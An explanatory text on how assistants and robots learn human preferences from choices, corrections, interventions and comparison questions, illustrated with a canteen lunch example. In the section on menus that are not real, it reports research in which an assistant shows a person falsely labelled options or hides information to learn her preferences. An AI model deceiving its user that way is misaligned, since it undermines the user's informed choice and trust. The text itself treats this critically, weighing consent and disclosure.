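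Even so, 17% of applicants surveyed by Rees-Jones (2018) said they had submitted an untruthful list. Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) gave medical students who had recently been through the match an incentivised task with the same algorithm, and 23% submitted untruthful lists. Some applicants may dread being rejected by their first choice, in which case a cautious list would not be a mistake. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* describes some applicants to degree programmes who rank a programme without a scholarship above the same programme with one, which such dread could hardly explain.

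An assistant can avoid most of this confusion by drawing the pair before it asks. Dana then sees two dishes and gets the one she picks, so she has nothing to work out. The expected value of her lunch is still 0.53, but the assistant learns only one comparison per lunch. To know the whole ranking, it must see every pair of dishes that are next to each other in the ranking, which takes an average of 4.5 lunches with three dishes and about 127 with ten. A written ranking takes one lunch however long the menu is, so on long menus the assistant may have to use one and accept some errors.

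### Changing the environment

A robot that learns by watching people may have no list to draw from, but it can still learn more if somebody changes the situation in which people act.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let a learner choose what each action leads to and then watch how a person with fixed preferences behaves. They proved that a learner with complete control over these consequences needs only a small, logarithmic number of experiments to tell apart reward functions that would lead to different behaviour in some environment. The units of the reward stay unknown, but they don't affect what the person does.

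The experiments can never rule out that the person does not care about anything, because an indifferent person could have behaved the same way in all of them.

A learner usually has only a few environments to choose from. For that case, Amin and Singh give a greedy method that picks the most informative environment at each step and comes close to the best possible selection.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simple search that uses known bonuses and penalties. In the canteen example, the assistant offers Dana a dish with a surcharge, measured in the same units as her utility, and she can take it or go without lunch. If she accepts the soup at a surcharge of 0.25 and refuses it at 0.5, its utility to her lies between those numbers. Each answer halves the remaining range, so seven answers locate a utility between −1 and 1 to within 0.01.

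The proof needs only about seven demonstrations, however many states there are, because each demonstration shows what the person would do in every state. For Dana, each demonstration means a separate decision about every dish. With five dishes she would make 35 decisions, which is more work than the number of demonstrations suggests. But the assistant learns how much she values each dish as well as how she ranks them, and it needs those values to tell whether soup is a good compromise for her and Omar.

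The assistant can also do without staged situations if it only needs to act well. In another version of the problem, Amin and colleagues let tasks arrive in any order. The assistant proposes a plan for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only when the plan falls short by more than a set amount, ε. The assistant keeps track of the reward functions it has not yet ruled out and acts on the one at the centre of that set, so each demonstration rules out a large part of the set. If the reward depends on d numbers, the assistant makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, however many tasks follow. But the person has to notice those mistakes and put up with them.

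*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) tests how to choose environments when demonstrations are scarce. In its maze, an expert walks to the nearest of three goals and avoids lava. Watching the expert repeatedly in the same maze reveals only one goal, just as watching Dana take the curry every day reveals only one dish. The learner can add or move obstacles, which is like closing the curry counter.

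The method looks for the maze in which the learner's current best plan would fall furthest short, on average, of the best plan for each reward function the learner still considers possible. It avoids mazes that nobody can solve, because every plan does equally badly there. After three mazes with two demonstrations each, the learner had found all three goals and most of the lava. Learners trained on a fixed maze or on random obstacles did not find all the goals, and some of the random mazes had no route to any goal.

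The results were less clear for harder simulated tasks. Kleine Buening and colleagues gave each method 50 demonstrations, then tested the inferred rewards in settings new to the learner. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches the expert.

| Test task | Selected environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 |
| Hopping robot | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 |
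| Running robot | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 |
| Swimming robot | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 |

Careful selection did better than random selection on two tasks and worse on two, and the standard errors are large enough that chance could explain any of these differences. The advantage of varied environments over a single one is more consistent. Variety seems to matter more than how the environments are chosen, at least when the random alternatives are all workable. On the swimming task, copying the expert directly, without trying to infer a reward, scored 130.

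These studies assume that the person acts on their own preferences in each environment and ignores what the learner will do later. This is reasonable if Dana is the only user. If she and Omar shared a robot, rearranging the obstacles would not stop them from exaggerating the way they did with the cleaning robot.

### Menus that are not real

An assistant can also keep the options the same and change what the person sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) asked in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* whether an assistant that fully shares a person's goals would ever have reason to do this. They define an action as interfering with observations if another action would have had the same effects but given the person more information.

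In one example, a person must choose between two computers for a job. She cares a great deal whether a computer is built for graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and slightly about who made the CPU. Both computers on offer today are CPU machines. The assistant will later have to choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her, so it makes one of today's computers look like a GPU machine and watches which she picks.

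Suppose the right type of computer is worth 1 to her and the right maker 0.1. With the false display, she loses 0.05 on average today because she can no longer choose by maker. Without it, the assistant would have to guess her preferred type later and would lose 0.5 on average, so the gain from the trick exceeds the loss the first time the assistant uses what it has learned.

Emmons and colleagues prove that in some situations an assistant needs such tricks to do as well as possible, if the person simply picks what is best for her at the time. She could make the tricks unnecessary by using her choice as a code, such as picking the first computer to mean "I prefer GPUs". But few people would agree on such a code in advance, let alone follow it when they preferred the second computer.

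The need also disappears if the person and the assistant can message each other, because she can then say which type she prefers. Emmons and colleagues reply that an assistant may have many decisions to make, and that asking about each one would be cumbersome. They are right that asking takes effort, but a single answer about GPUs would serve for many later decisions, just as a single false menu would.

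Hiding information can also help people who make errors. In another of their examples, one of two settings for a computer command is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal chance. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so someone who reads the summary expects the better setting to be worth 4. Under the noisy-choice formula with β = 1, the reader gets 3.93 on average from the summary and 3.86 from the manual. The manual does worse because it sometimes shows that little is at stake, and people then choose less reliably.

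The evidence for all this is theoretical. Emmons and colleagues simulated an assistant that hid products from a noisy shopper, but the simulations did not include false menus that test preferences or involve human subjects.

### Control and consent

Dana loses 0.2 on the day the curry counter is closed, whether the assistant explains why or tells her that the curry has sold out. Either way she takes the soup, and the assistant learns that it is her second choice. The assistant therefore learns no more by lying than it would by restricting her options openly, and if she finds out about the lie, she will have reason to doubt later "sold out" signs, including true ones.

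Secrecy would also defeat the random draw. Dana has a reason to rank soup above fish only if she knows the pair may come up and believes the assistant will honour the result. If she suspects it will serve the curry anyway, she again has no reason to care how she orders the lower places on her list.

False menus could also work if she knows that some menus are tests. If she is the only principal, she still does best to pick what she really prefers, because the assistant will use her answer to serve her. Emmons and colleagues show that a person who knows the assistant's policy can keep accurate beliefs about how likely things are, even when the assistant hides some of them, so they call this interference rather than deception. A person who doesn't know the policy lacks that protection. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override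 it.

Dana has to consent before the draw. If she could reject a drawn pair and have the curry instead, she would do so whenever soup and fish came up, and how she ranked those two would never matter. The assistant can let her leave the scheme on any morning before it draws, and remove any dish she can't eat before she ranks the rest. It can also let her refuse a drawn pair and go without lunch. She would rather have the soup than nothing, so her ranking will still matter.

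## Reading comparisons from corrections and interventions

An assistant can also learn comparisons when the person it serves overrules it. Suppose it tells Dana each morning what lunch it is about to order for her, and she can let the order stand, cancel it or replace it. If it announces fish and she replaces it with soup, she has compared two dishes without anyone asking her a question or making a dish unavailable. She also gets a better lunch, and all she has to do is reply.

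### From an intervention to a comparison

Jeon and colleagues proposed a general method for interpreting behaviour of this kind. The assistant first works out which options the person was choosing from, even if nobody listed them. It then translates each option into something the assistant itself could do, because a reward function can score a course of action but not a push or the press of a button. After that, the noisy-choice formula applies as it does to any other choice.

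When Dana replaces an order, the simplest menu has two items, the assistant's plan a and her replacement b:

P(replace a with b) = exp(β·u(b)) / [exp(β·u(b)) + exp(β·u(a))]

Suppose the assistant thinks she is equally likely to value soup at 0.4 and fish at 0, or the other way round. With β = 5, she would replace fish with soup 88% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second. If she makes that replacement, the assistant's confidence in the first case rises from 50% to 88%.

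Switching a robot off is harder to interpret, because the person names no alternative. Suppose Omar switches off the office cleaning robot ten minutes into its 40-minute run. He could either switch it off, which results in ten minutes of cleaning followed by 30 minutes of standing still, or leave it alone, which results in the full run. The robot learns that Omar prefers the first outcome to the second, but not which part of the remaining run he objected to or what he would have liked instead.

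Someone who pushes a robot arm away from a table chooses among many more alternatives, since they could have pushed it in any other way. The push moves the arm at only one moment, so the robot infers a full path by bending its original path smoothly through the new point while keeping the start and end fixed. It then compares this path with the ones other pushes would have produced. All of these paths end in the same place, so the push gives no evidence about whether the robot was heading for the right destination.

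The length of the menu also determines how much the assistant learns from Dana. If she replaces fish with curry and the menu holds only those two dishes, the assistant learns only how she compares those two. If it assumes she could have named any of the canteen's five dishes, it learns as much from the same reply as if she had picked the curry from the full menu.

Jeon and colleagues add that a person's choice between kinds of intervention is itself evidence. If Dana could have replaced the fish but cancelled lunch instead, probably none of the dishes appealed to her that day. An assistant would miss this if it read the cancellation as rejecting only the fish.

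### Reading silence

Most mornings Dana does nothing. In Jeon and colleagues' menu for switching a robot off, doing nothing means the person prefers the robot's plan to stopping. That menu leaves out the effort of intervening, but the assistant can include it by subtracting a penalty from the utility of every replacement. The table shows how often Dana would leave an announced dish alone if she could replace it with either of the other two. Her utilities are 0.6 for curry, 0.4 for soup and 0 for fish, and β is 5.

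| Effort of replying | Curry announced | Soup announced | Fish announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 37% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 91% | 61% | 14% |
| 1 | 99.7% | 98% | 84% |

If replying takes a lot of effort, Dana stays silent whatever the assistant announces, and her silence shows almost nothing about what she likes.

Moderate effort in replying can be useful, though. Suppose Dana never makes a mistake. If replying takes no effort, she replaces every other dish with curry, and the assistant learns only her favourite. If replying takes enough effort that she does it only for a gain above 0.3, she leaves the soup alone, because switching to curry would gain her only 0.2, but she replaces the fish, because that gains her 0.6. Every dish she leaves alone is within 0.3 of her favourite and every dish she replaces is further below it, so the assistant can tell that she ranks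 soup above fish. This works only if the assistant announces both dishes and replying takes about the same effort each time. If Dana was in a meeting on the day it announced soup, her silence may mean only that she was busy.

### When the assistant is wrong about the menu

Suppose the curry is sold out all week and the assistant doesn't know. Each day it announces fish, and Dana replaces it with soup. The assistant considers two possibilities equally likely at first: she values curry at 0.6 and soup at 0.4, or the reverse. Because it thinks she could have had curry, it will be 99% sure by Friday that she prefers soup. If it knew the menu was only soup and fish, it would be only 60% sure, because she would usually pick soup over fish whether or not she prefers it to curry.

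Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Jonnavittula and Losey analysed it for demonstrations in *I Know What You Meant* (2020), since a person's abilities often limit what they can show. In their main example, someone uses a joystick to guide a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee, and even their best attempt spills some. A robot that assumes they could have produced any motion concludes that they wanted to spill it.

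Jonnavittula and Losey proved that, when the person makes no errors, a robot that considers options the person never had can become certain of the wrong reward function, because one of those options may be better than what the person did. They also proved that, under the same assumption, a robot that leaves out real options never rules out the true reward function, since the person's choice is still the best of any smaller set that contains it. In the worst case, this robot considers only what the person did and learns nothing.

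Learning which options people have from their demonstrations alone takes too long, because people mostly demonstrate their best options. Suppose a person with β = 5 can either tilt a cup or turn it upside down, and turning it upside down earns 1 unit less reward. The chance that they turn it upside down at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

The robot therefore generates alternatives that the person could easily have produced. It alters their motion by adding small random errors, using fewer joystick commands, or holding each command for longer. In the coffee example, these alternatives spill more than the person's own motion did, so the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

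Ten students at Virginia Tech tested the method by controlling a seven-joint robot arm with a joystick that moved in two directions. They demonstrated each of three tasks three to five times: dropping rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle, stacking a marker and carrying coffee upright. The researchers restricted the controls or disturbed the arm so that nobody could show the task properly. They compared the method with a robot that assumed any motion was possible and with one that accounted only for random errors. The method estimated the true reward more accurately and planned better motions than either, and the students rated it significantly higher.

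The experiment covered only the situation the method was designed for. If a skilled user tilted the cup on purpose, the robot might mistake the tilt for clumsiness and undo it. The cautious approach for Dana's assistant is to conclude only that she prefers soup to fish, though the assistant will then need more replies to learn her whole ranking.

### Combining different kinds of feedback

Once the assistant has turned each act into a choice from a menu, it can combine the choices. Jeon and colleagues do this by multiplying the probabilities of everything the person did, assuming that each act depends only on the person's utilities and that the person's errors are independent.

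They illustrate this with a robot arm that has to balance path efficiency against distance from a person and from a table. The robot starts with 1,371 possible ways to weight these goals. The designer's reward function for two training scenes rules out many of them, but some of the remaining weightings produce bad paths in new scenes. After one improved path and one comparison between two paths, every remaining weighting gives the right behaviour in all four scenes. In a separate simulation, demonstrations were the most informative feedback at first, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning.

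This robot was given a list of the features that might matter. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey do without such a list by training a neural network to score motions directly. The network learns to score a person's demonstration or correction above slightly altered versions of it, and to score whole motions in the order the person ranked them. Mehta and Losey report that participants in their user study preferred the robot trained this way to ones trained with existing imitation methods, and that its motions came closer to what people intended.

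Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, treat a person's ordinary work as feedback. In their experiment, a robot passes ingredients to a person assembling pizzas. If the person puts on the cheese before the sauce, the robot infers that they prefer this to every other step available at that point, and that it should pass the cheese first too. People can also press one of two buttons to mark the robot's last action as acceptable or unacceptable.

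In 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each, the robot's average error in estimating the person's preferences was 0.25 with the buttons alone, 0.24 with the person's actions alone and 0.15 with both. It did worse when it misjudged how reliably the simulated person acted.

The results with 21 real participants, who made three pizzas each, were less clear:

| Feedback used | Error in estimated preferences | Robot actions that conflicted with preferences |
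|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 1.01 | 47% |
| Person's own actions only | 0.91 | 33% |
| Both | 0.85 | 36% |

The differences in error were not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and Candon and colleagues advise caution. The person's own actions seem at least as informative as the buttons, but the experiment doesn't show that adding the buttons helps. Participants also chose their preferences from a prepared set, so the robot didn't have to discover which features of the task mattered to them.

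### Takeovers as training data

Robot engineers already collect many interventions, in which a person watches the robot work and takes the controls when it goes wrong. The usual training method, HG-DAgger, teaches the robot to copy what the person did. It doesn't use the other half of the comparison, which is what the robot would have done.

Several recent methods keep both the person's action and the action the robot would have taken. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025), the system records the robot's proposed action every 0.2 seconds, along with the person's action if they have taken over. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) pairs ten steps of human control with the ten steps the robot would have taken from the same position.

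*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lets the operator intervene earlier. A headset displays the robot's planned movements for the next 1.5 seconds as coloured trails in the room, and the operator takes over when the trails look wrong. While the operator is in control, the robot keeps planning every half second. The system treats each of these plans as rejected and pairs it with the movement the robot executed under the operator's control over the same 1.5 seconds. When the operator hands back control, the system counts the latest plan as accepted. Training then makes the robot more likely to produce the executed movement than the rejected one.

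The system treats an operator's decision to keep control as a rejection of every plan displayed. This is sometimes wrong, because an operator halfway through lifting a pot may just want to finish.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on four tasks: picking up a banana, folding a towel, putting a carrot in a pot on a stove and closing the lid, and putting a lemon in a drawer. Its success rate, averaged across tasks and amounts of initial training, was 70.3%, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger. With a larger pretrained model, which they tested on three of the tasks, the averages were 76.9% and 57.8%.

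Those comparisons change both the timing of the corrections and the training method, because the HG-DAgger robots learned from people who had no preview and often intervened after an error. A further experiment separates the two. It used five rounds of corrections for each condition, and the mixed condition combined two early rounds with three late ones. Each figure is the success rate over 25 attempts, so chance alone could easily shift it by ten percentage points.

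| Training method and timing of corrections | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, late | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% | 37% |
| Copying, early | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% | 40% |
| Copying, mixed | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% | 52% |
| Comparing, late | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% | 31% |
| Comparing, early | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% | 54% |
| Comparing, mixed | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% | 12% |

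Comparing does better than copying when all the corrections are early, but worse when they are late. Copying a mixture of early and late corrections works about as well on average as the new method, without using the rejected plans.

The collapse in the last row suggests that pooling comparisons from different sources is risky. One possible reason is that late corrections teach the robot to prefer backing up and trying again, while early ones teach it to carry on, so the two sets of comparisons may contradict each other. Robots trained on late corrections did often make recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong, about ten times as often as those trained on early ones.

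### Which action was to blame

When a person intervenes late, the assistant has to work out which of its earlier actions caused the problem. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) labels a fixed number of steps before each takeover as undesirable. If that number is too small, the labels miss the original mistake, and if it is too large, they include steps that were fine.

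In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) ask the person after an intervention how late it was, from 1 (the robot had made a minor mistake) to 4 (it had already crashed or the person could no longer save it). They assume that a person intervenes once the robot's recent errors add up to more than that person will tolerate, and treat the answer as a measure of that tolerance.

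This lets them compare whole stretches of driving. If one stretch triggered an intervention at tolerance 3, its errors add up to more than 3. If another passed without an intervention at tolerance 2, its errors add up to 2 at most, so the first stretch was worse. If the tolerances were the other way round, both stretches could have errors adding up to 2.5, so they couldn't be ranked. The system learns from many such pairs how bad each action is, and the robot then avoids the worst actions even in places where nobody intervened.

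Human experts supervised a simulated car in three traffic settings. They did not always react in time, and sometimes they waited to see whether the car would recover. The table gives the share of test drives that ended early because the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues' method | 34% | 24% | 40% |
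| Copying corrections (HG-DAgger) | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| Asking experts to compare pairs of drives | 83% | 32% | 46% |
| Penalising actions just before a takeover | 100% | 30% | 44% |

The gain is large on the highway, where the experts intervened more than 2,200 times, and small at the intersection. Zhu and colleagues gave the direct-question method at least as many comparisons as there were interventions, so on the highway the car learned more from an intervention than from an answer. Their own method also learned from extra unsupervised drives, in which the system labelled crashes automatically. Without those drives, 50% of highway tests ended early. When the system used a rough guess at the delay instead of the expert's answer, 58% did.

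The comparisons were not enough on their own. The method also teaches the car that actions get worse the further they stray from the expert's, and without this part, 99% of highway drives ended early.

Another way to avoid the question of blame is to show people the consequences in advance. The method in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Jiang et al., 2025) displays the robot's predicted path and applies the person's objection to the future positions on it as well as the current one. It has been tried only on simulated driving and manipulation tasks.

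### What corrections leave out

A correction compares only the assistant's proposal with what the person chooses instead. If the assistant always announces curry, Dana's favourite, she has no reason to reply, and it never learns how she ranks soup and fish. As it gets better at guessing her favourite, it collects fewer comparisons, so it gets no better at choosing a substitute when the curry runs out. It could deliberately announce dishes she likes less, but then she would have to keep correcting it, and she would get a worse meal whenever she forgot.

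People also fail to correct errors they don't notice. When the burden of replying is 0.1, Dana is about 14 times as likely to stay silent about curry as about fish. If she reads only half of the announcements, the ratio falls to 1.7, because most of her silence about fish then comes from days when she didn't look. Zhu and colleagues expect people to become less attentive as a robot improves and they come to trust it. An assistant that kept interpreting silence the same way would then become more confident as its evidence weakened. People can't notice some errors however closely they look, such as an ingredient Dana would object to but can't taste.

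All these methods treat corrections as sincere, which is reasonable when the assistant serves one person. Suppose it serves two, Dana and Omar, and announces soup for their shared lunch. Dana would gain 0.2 if curry replaced the soup, but she loses 0.3 by replying, so she wouldn't reply if only today's lunch mattered. If the assistant uses corrections to plan later lunches, though, she may accept a loss of 0.1 today to get curry more often. An assistant that treats her correction as sincere would then conclude that she likes soup much less than she does.

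## Asking for comparisons, rankings and ratings directly

An assistant can ask Dana to compare the dishes it is unsure about instead of waiting for corrections. That way, it can learn from her answers without serving anyone a bad lunch. Answering takes her time and attention, and how much depends on the kind of question.

Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, describes several ways for a robot to ask. People can choose between two options, pick the best of several, rank them all, or place their answer on a scale between two options to show how strongly they lean. The assistant could also ask for a separate score for each option. With five dishes, the main formats compare as follows:

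| Question | What Dana does | Most the assistant can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | Picks the better of two dishes | 1 bit | The assistant has to ask many times |
| Best of several | Picks her favourite of the five | 2.3 bits | The other four stay unordered |
| Ranking | Puts all five in order | 6.9 bits | She may have to make seven or more comparisons in her head |
| Scores | Gives each dish a number from 1 to 10 | 16.6 bits | The numbers shift with her mood and with what else is on offer |

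In theory, scores convey the most information, but only if Dana uses all ten numbers equally often and always means the same thing by a 7.

### Why comparing is easier than scoring

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubts that people can score actions well enough to guide an assistant. When he imagines rating an action between 0 and 1, his score depends on what the system can do and what else it could have done. He often has no sense of how good an option is by itself, but can still say which of two is better.

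Scores also have to be both sensitive and consistent, and these requirements conflict. If a slightly better action gets the same score, the assistant has no incentive to improve, but if scores are inconsistent, the differences between them are mostly noise. Suppose the canteen improves its soup a little, raising its utility to Dana from 0.40 to 0.42. On a five-point scale, her score would probably stay the same. On a hundred-point scale, it should rise by two points, but if her scores vary by ten points depending on how hungry she is, the better soup could easily score lower. If she tastes both soups at one sitting, her hunger affects them equally, and she only has to say which she prefers.

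Comparisons still contain errors. At β = 5, Dana would pick the better soup only 52.5% of the time, and the assistant would need about 1,100 answers before the majority answer had a 95% chance of being right.

A set of comparisons may not fit any ranking. Dana might prefer curry to soup, soup to fish and fish to curry. Christiano proposes treating the comparisons as a game in which two players each name an action and the player whose action the person prefers wins. With Dana's three dishes, the best strategy is to name each one a third of the time. In general, the best strategy uses an action only if, for every rival, there is some opposing action against which it does better than the rival would.

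Christiano thinks asking people to compare actions would work for most purposes even if they say only which action is better, not by how much. One of his examples shows when that is risky. An assistant has to decide whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes its overseer knows whether the bridge is sound. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has the highest expected rating, at 0.99. Answers that say only which of two actions is better have the same flaw. On a scale from −1 to 1, the overseer could instead rate crossing a sound bridge 0.001 better than a detour and crossing a collapsing one 1 worse. Crossing would then be about 0.009 worse than the detour on average, so the assistant would take the detour.

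### Turning answers into evidence

An answer about two options follows the same formula as a correction that replaces one dish with another. A simpler way to write it uses only the gap between the utilities:

P(a over b) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β × (u(a) − u(b)))]

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. With her usual utilities and β = 5, Dana picks curry over soup 73% of the time, soup over fish 88% of the time and curry over fish 95% of the time.

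These rates also show how strongly people feel, as noisy picks from a longer menu do. If Dana and Omar each compare curry with soup many times, soup wins 57% of their combined answers. If both cared mainly about their favourites, with utilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, their rankings would be the same but curry would win 68%. The assistant could distinguish these cases without asking for scores, if their errors follow the formula.

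*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) uses the Plackett–Luce model for rankings. The model treats a ranking as a series of choices: the person picks the best option, then the best of those left, and so on. Dana's chance of ranking the three dishes correctly is therefore 62%, the same as in the overriding procedure.

A ranking of k options also gives k(k − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) explains that, under the Plackett–Luce model, the probability that a ranking places one option above another equals the probability that the person would choose it if asked about only those two. But the comparisons are not independent. If Dana ranks curry above soup and soup above fish, then curry must be above fish, so the third comparison adds no information.

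An assistant that counts every pair as a separate answer becomes overconfident. Suppose it has to work out whether Dana or Omar wrote an unsigned ballot that ranks curry first, soup second and fish last. Under the ranking formula, the ballot is 66 times as likely to be Dana's as Omar's. Multiplying the probabilities of the three pairs would make it about 400 times as likely. The error grows with longer lists, because the number of pairs rises faster than the information in the ranking.

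### How many options to show

| Options shown | Pairs in a ranking | Most a single pick conveys | Most a ranking conveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 3 | 3 | 1.6 bits | 2.6 bits |
| 4 | 6 | 2 bits | 4.6 bits |
| 5 | 10 | 2.3 bits | 6.9 bits |
| 9 | 36 | 3.2 bits | 18.5 bits |

Long menus are a poor use of people's time if they only pick their favourite. The information per option peaks at 0.53 bits with three options and falls to 0.46 with five. With rankings, it keeps rising as the list grows, because the person examines each option once and then uses it in several comparisons. This is useful when options take time to examine, such as pages of text or videos of a robot. It helps Dana much less with dishes she knows by heart, because she has little to examine and still has to make all the comparisons.

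Palan and colleagues tested both formats on simulated people in a driving task and a moon-landing task. Ranking three options taught the robot as much as picking the best of five. This may be because a ranking of three holds up to 2.6 bits and a pick from five up to 2.3, as the table shows. However, the simulation did not account for real people finding ranking harder than picking.

*Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017), a study of how a machine-learning conference judged its submissions, cites warnings from earlier survey research that ranking takes more attention than rating and is very demanding with more than a handful of statements. When one survey asked people to rank 18 values, the results were unstable. The conference's reviewers, however, agreed with one another about as often when ranking papers as when scoring them. Those reviewers were experts who had already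 read the papers, so it is safer to ask other people to rank only three to five options.

### Asking compared with watching

Whether the assistant should ask for a comparison depends on how reliably the person acts. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that, when people were equally reliable at both, demonstrations taught a simulated robot more than comparisons did if reliability (β) was high, and less if it was low. Someone giving a demonstration chooses from everything they could do, and if they choose carelessly, they will often do something that reveals little. With a comparison, the robot chooses the options and can leave out uninformative ones.

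People are rarely equally reliable at giving demonstrations and answering comparison questions. The paper also reports a study in which seven people guided a simulated agent around a grid with slippery controls and answered questions about pairs of routes. Their answers were close to perfect, unlike their demonstrations. A robot that estimated β separately for each kind of feedback learned more from the demonstrations than one that assumed β = 1, and it gained most when it could also choose which kind to ask for.

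To estimate β, the experimenters gave people a known goal and checked how well their answers served it. Dana's assistant could do something similar by asking her which of two dishes is cheaper, although she may be more careful about prices than about tastes. If the assistant has to guess β, it should guess low. Suppose Dana prefers soup to fish by 0.4 but clicks on fish by mistake. An assistant that assumes β = 1 will calculate that she is 1.5 times as likely to prefer fish by 0.4 as to prefer soup by 0.4. If it assumes β = 20, it will calculate that she is about 3,000 times as likely to, and will have no reason to ask again.

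Palan and colleagues combine demonstrations with questions in a method called DemPref. A demonstration gives the robot a rough estimate of the reward function, and questions then refine it. In three simulated tasks, a robot that had seen one demonstration learned as much from 10 questions as a robot that had seen none learned from 20 to 35. On the task with the hardest controls, however, the robot did worse with three poor demonstrations than with one.

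In another test of DemPref, 15 people taught a robot arm to reach a target while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person trained the arm once with five demonstrations, and once with one demonstration and 15 questions. Significantly more people thought the arm trained with questions did the task better, and significantly more would choose that system again (p = 0.02 for both). Many of the arms trained on demonstrations alone never reached for the target, because they had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle.

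People did not find answering the questions significantly easier than giving demonstrations (p = 0.3). Several complained about the wait, since the system took about 45 seconds to produce each question, or 11 minutes for all 15. One participant couldn't tell what the questions were for.

Questions would have another advantage even if the controls were better, because they can be about how someone wants the assistant to behave, while a demonstration shows how that person behaves. Palan and colleagues cite research which found that people don't want a self-driving car to drive as aggressively as they do.

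### Choosing a question people can answer

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, extended DemPref. They proved that a robot that will use both demonstrations and preference questions learns at least as much by collecting the demonstrations first, because it can then ask more informative questions. In their simulations, the order made only a small difference. The proof does not show whether a demonstration is worth requesting at all, which depends on β and on how much effort the demonstration takes.

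The main concern is which question to ask. Suppose a self-driving car has narrowed its owner's preferred merging speed to between 20 and 30 miles per hour. To split the range in half, it asks whether the owner would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1. A reliable answer would be informative, but the owner can't give one because nobody can feel the difference.

An earlier method, volume removal, makes this mistake because it looks for questions whose answers the robot can't predict. Two identical options fit that description perfectly, and Bıyık and colleagues proved that such a question gets the highest possible score under the method. They replace it with this measure:

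information gained = (robot's uncertainty about the answer) − (uncertainty left if it knew the person's preferences)

Suppose the assistant knows that curry is worth 0.6 to Dana, but not whether soup is worth 0.4 and fish 0, or the reverse. With β = 5, it could ask any of these:

| Question | Robot's uncertainty | Uncertainty if it knew her preferences | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup or fish? | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |
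| Curry or soup? | 0.63 bits | 0.56 bits | 0.07 bits |
| Two identical bowls of pasta? | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

Volume removal would rate the pasta question as highly as the one about soup and fish. Watching Dana choose freely from all three dishes would yield 0.14 bits of information, because she usually takes the curry.

The assistant can use the same measure to decide when to stop. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for asking each question from the information it provides, and the robot stops once no remaining question provides more information than its penalty. Suppose the penalty for asking Dana a question is 0.1 bits. The first question about soup and fish is worth asking, and if she picks soup, repeating it would add 0.21 bits, so the assistant asks again. If she picks soup a second time, a third question would add only 0.04 bits, so it stops. This assumes that she makes a fresh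 judgement each time, but she would more likely remember what she said. The assistant also has to express her annoyance in bits, and nobody has a good way to do that.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods with 15 people on two simulated tasks, driving and tossing an object into baskets with a robot, and with 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order. People rated the new method's questions as easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). On the two simulated tasks, they also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart with the new method and preferred the behaviour learned from it. All participants ranked the task's features in plain words before they started, which probably made their answers more consistent than an ordinary user's.

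The assistant can also let people answer that two options are about equal. In simulations, this reduced the number of wrong answers because people no longer had to guess. It would suit Dana if she has no preference between pasta and salad, although the assistant couldn't tell from one button whether she finds them equally good or can't compare them.

### Where people's answers become unreliable

An assistant asks people for comparisons mainly to learn their lower choices, but their answers about those may be the least reliable. *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (2026) asked researchers to choose between pairs of publication venues and inferred a ranking for each person. About 3% of the choices contradicted the person's own ranking, and 55.7% of people had no contradictions at all. The contradictions tended to involve venues lower in the ranking.

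The pattern isn't universal. *Exponential-Family Random Graph Models for Rank-Order Relational Data* (2012) compared people's reported rankings of those they interacted with to observations of how much they interacted. The middle ranks were the least accurate. People may notice both whom they see most and whom they hardly see. Similarly, Dana may be equally sure that she loves the curry and that she hates the fish.

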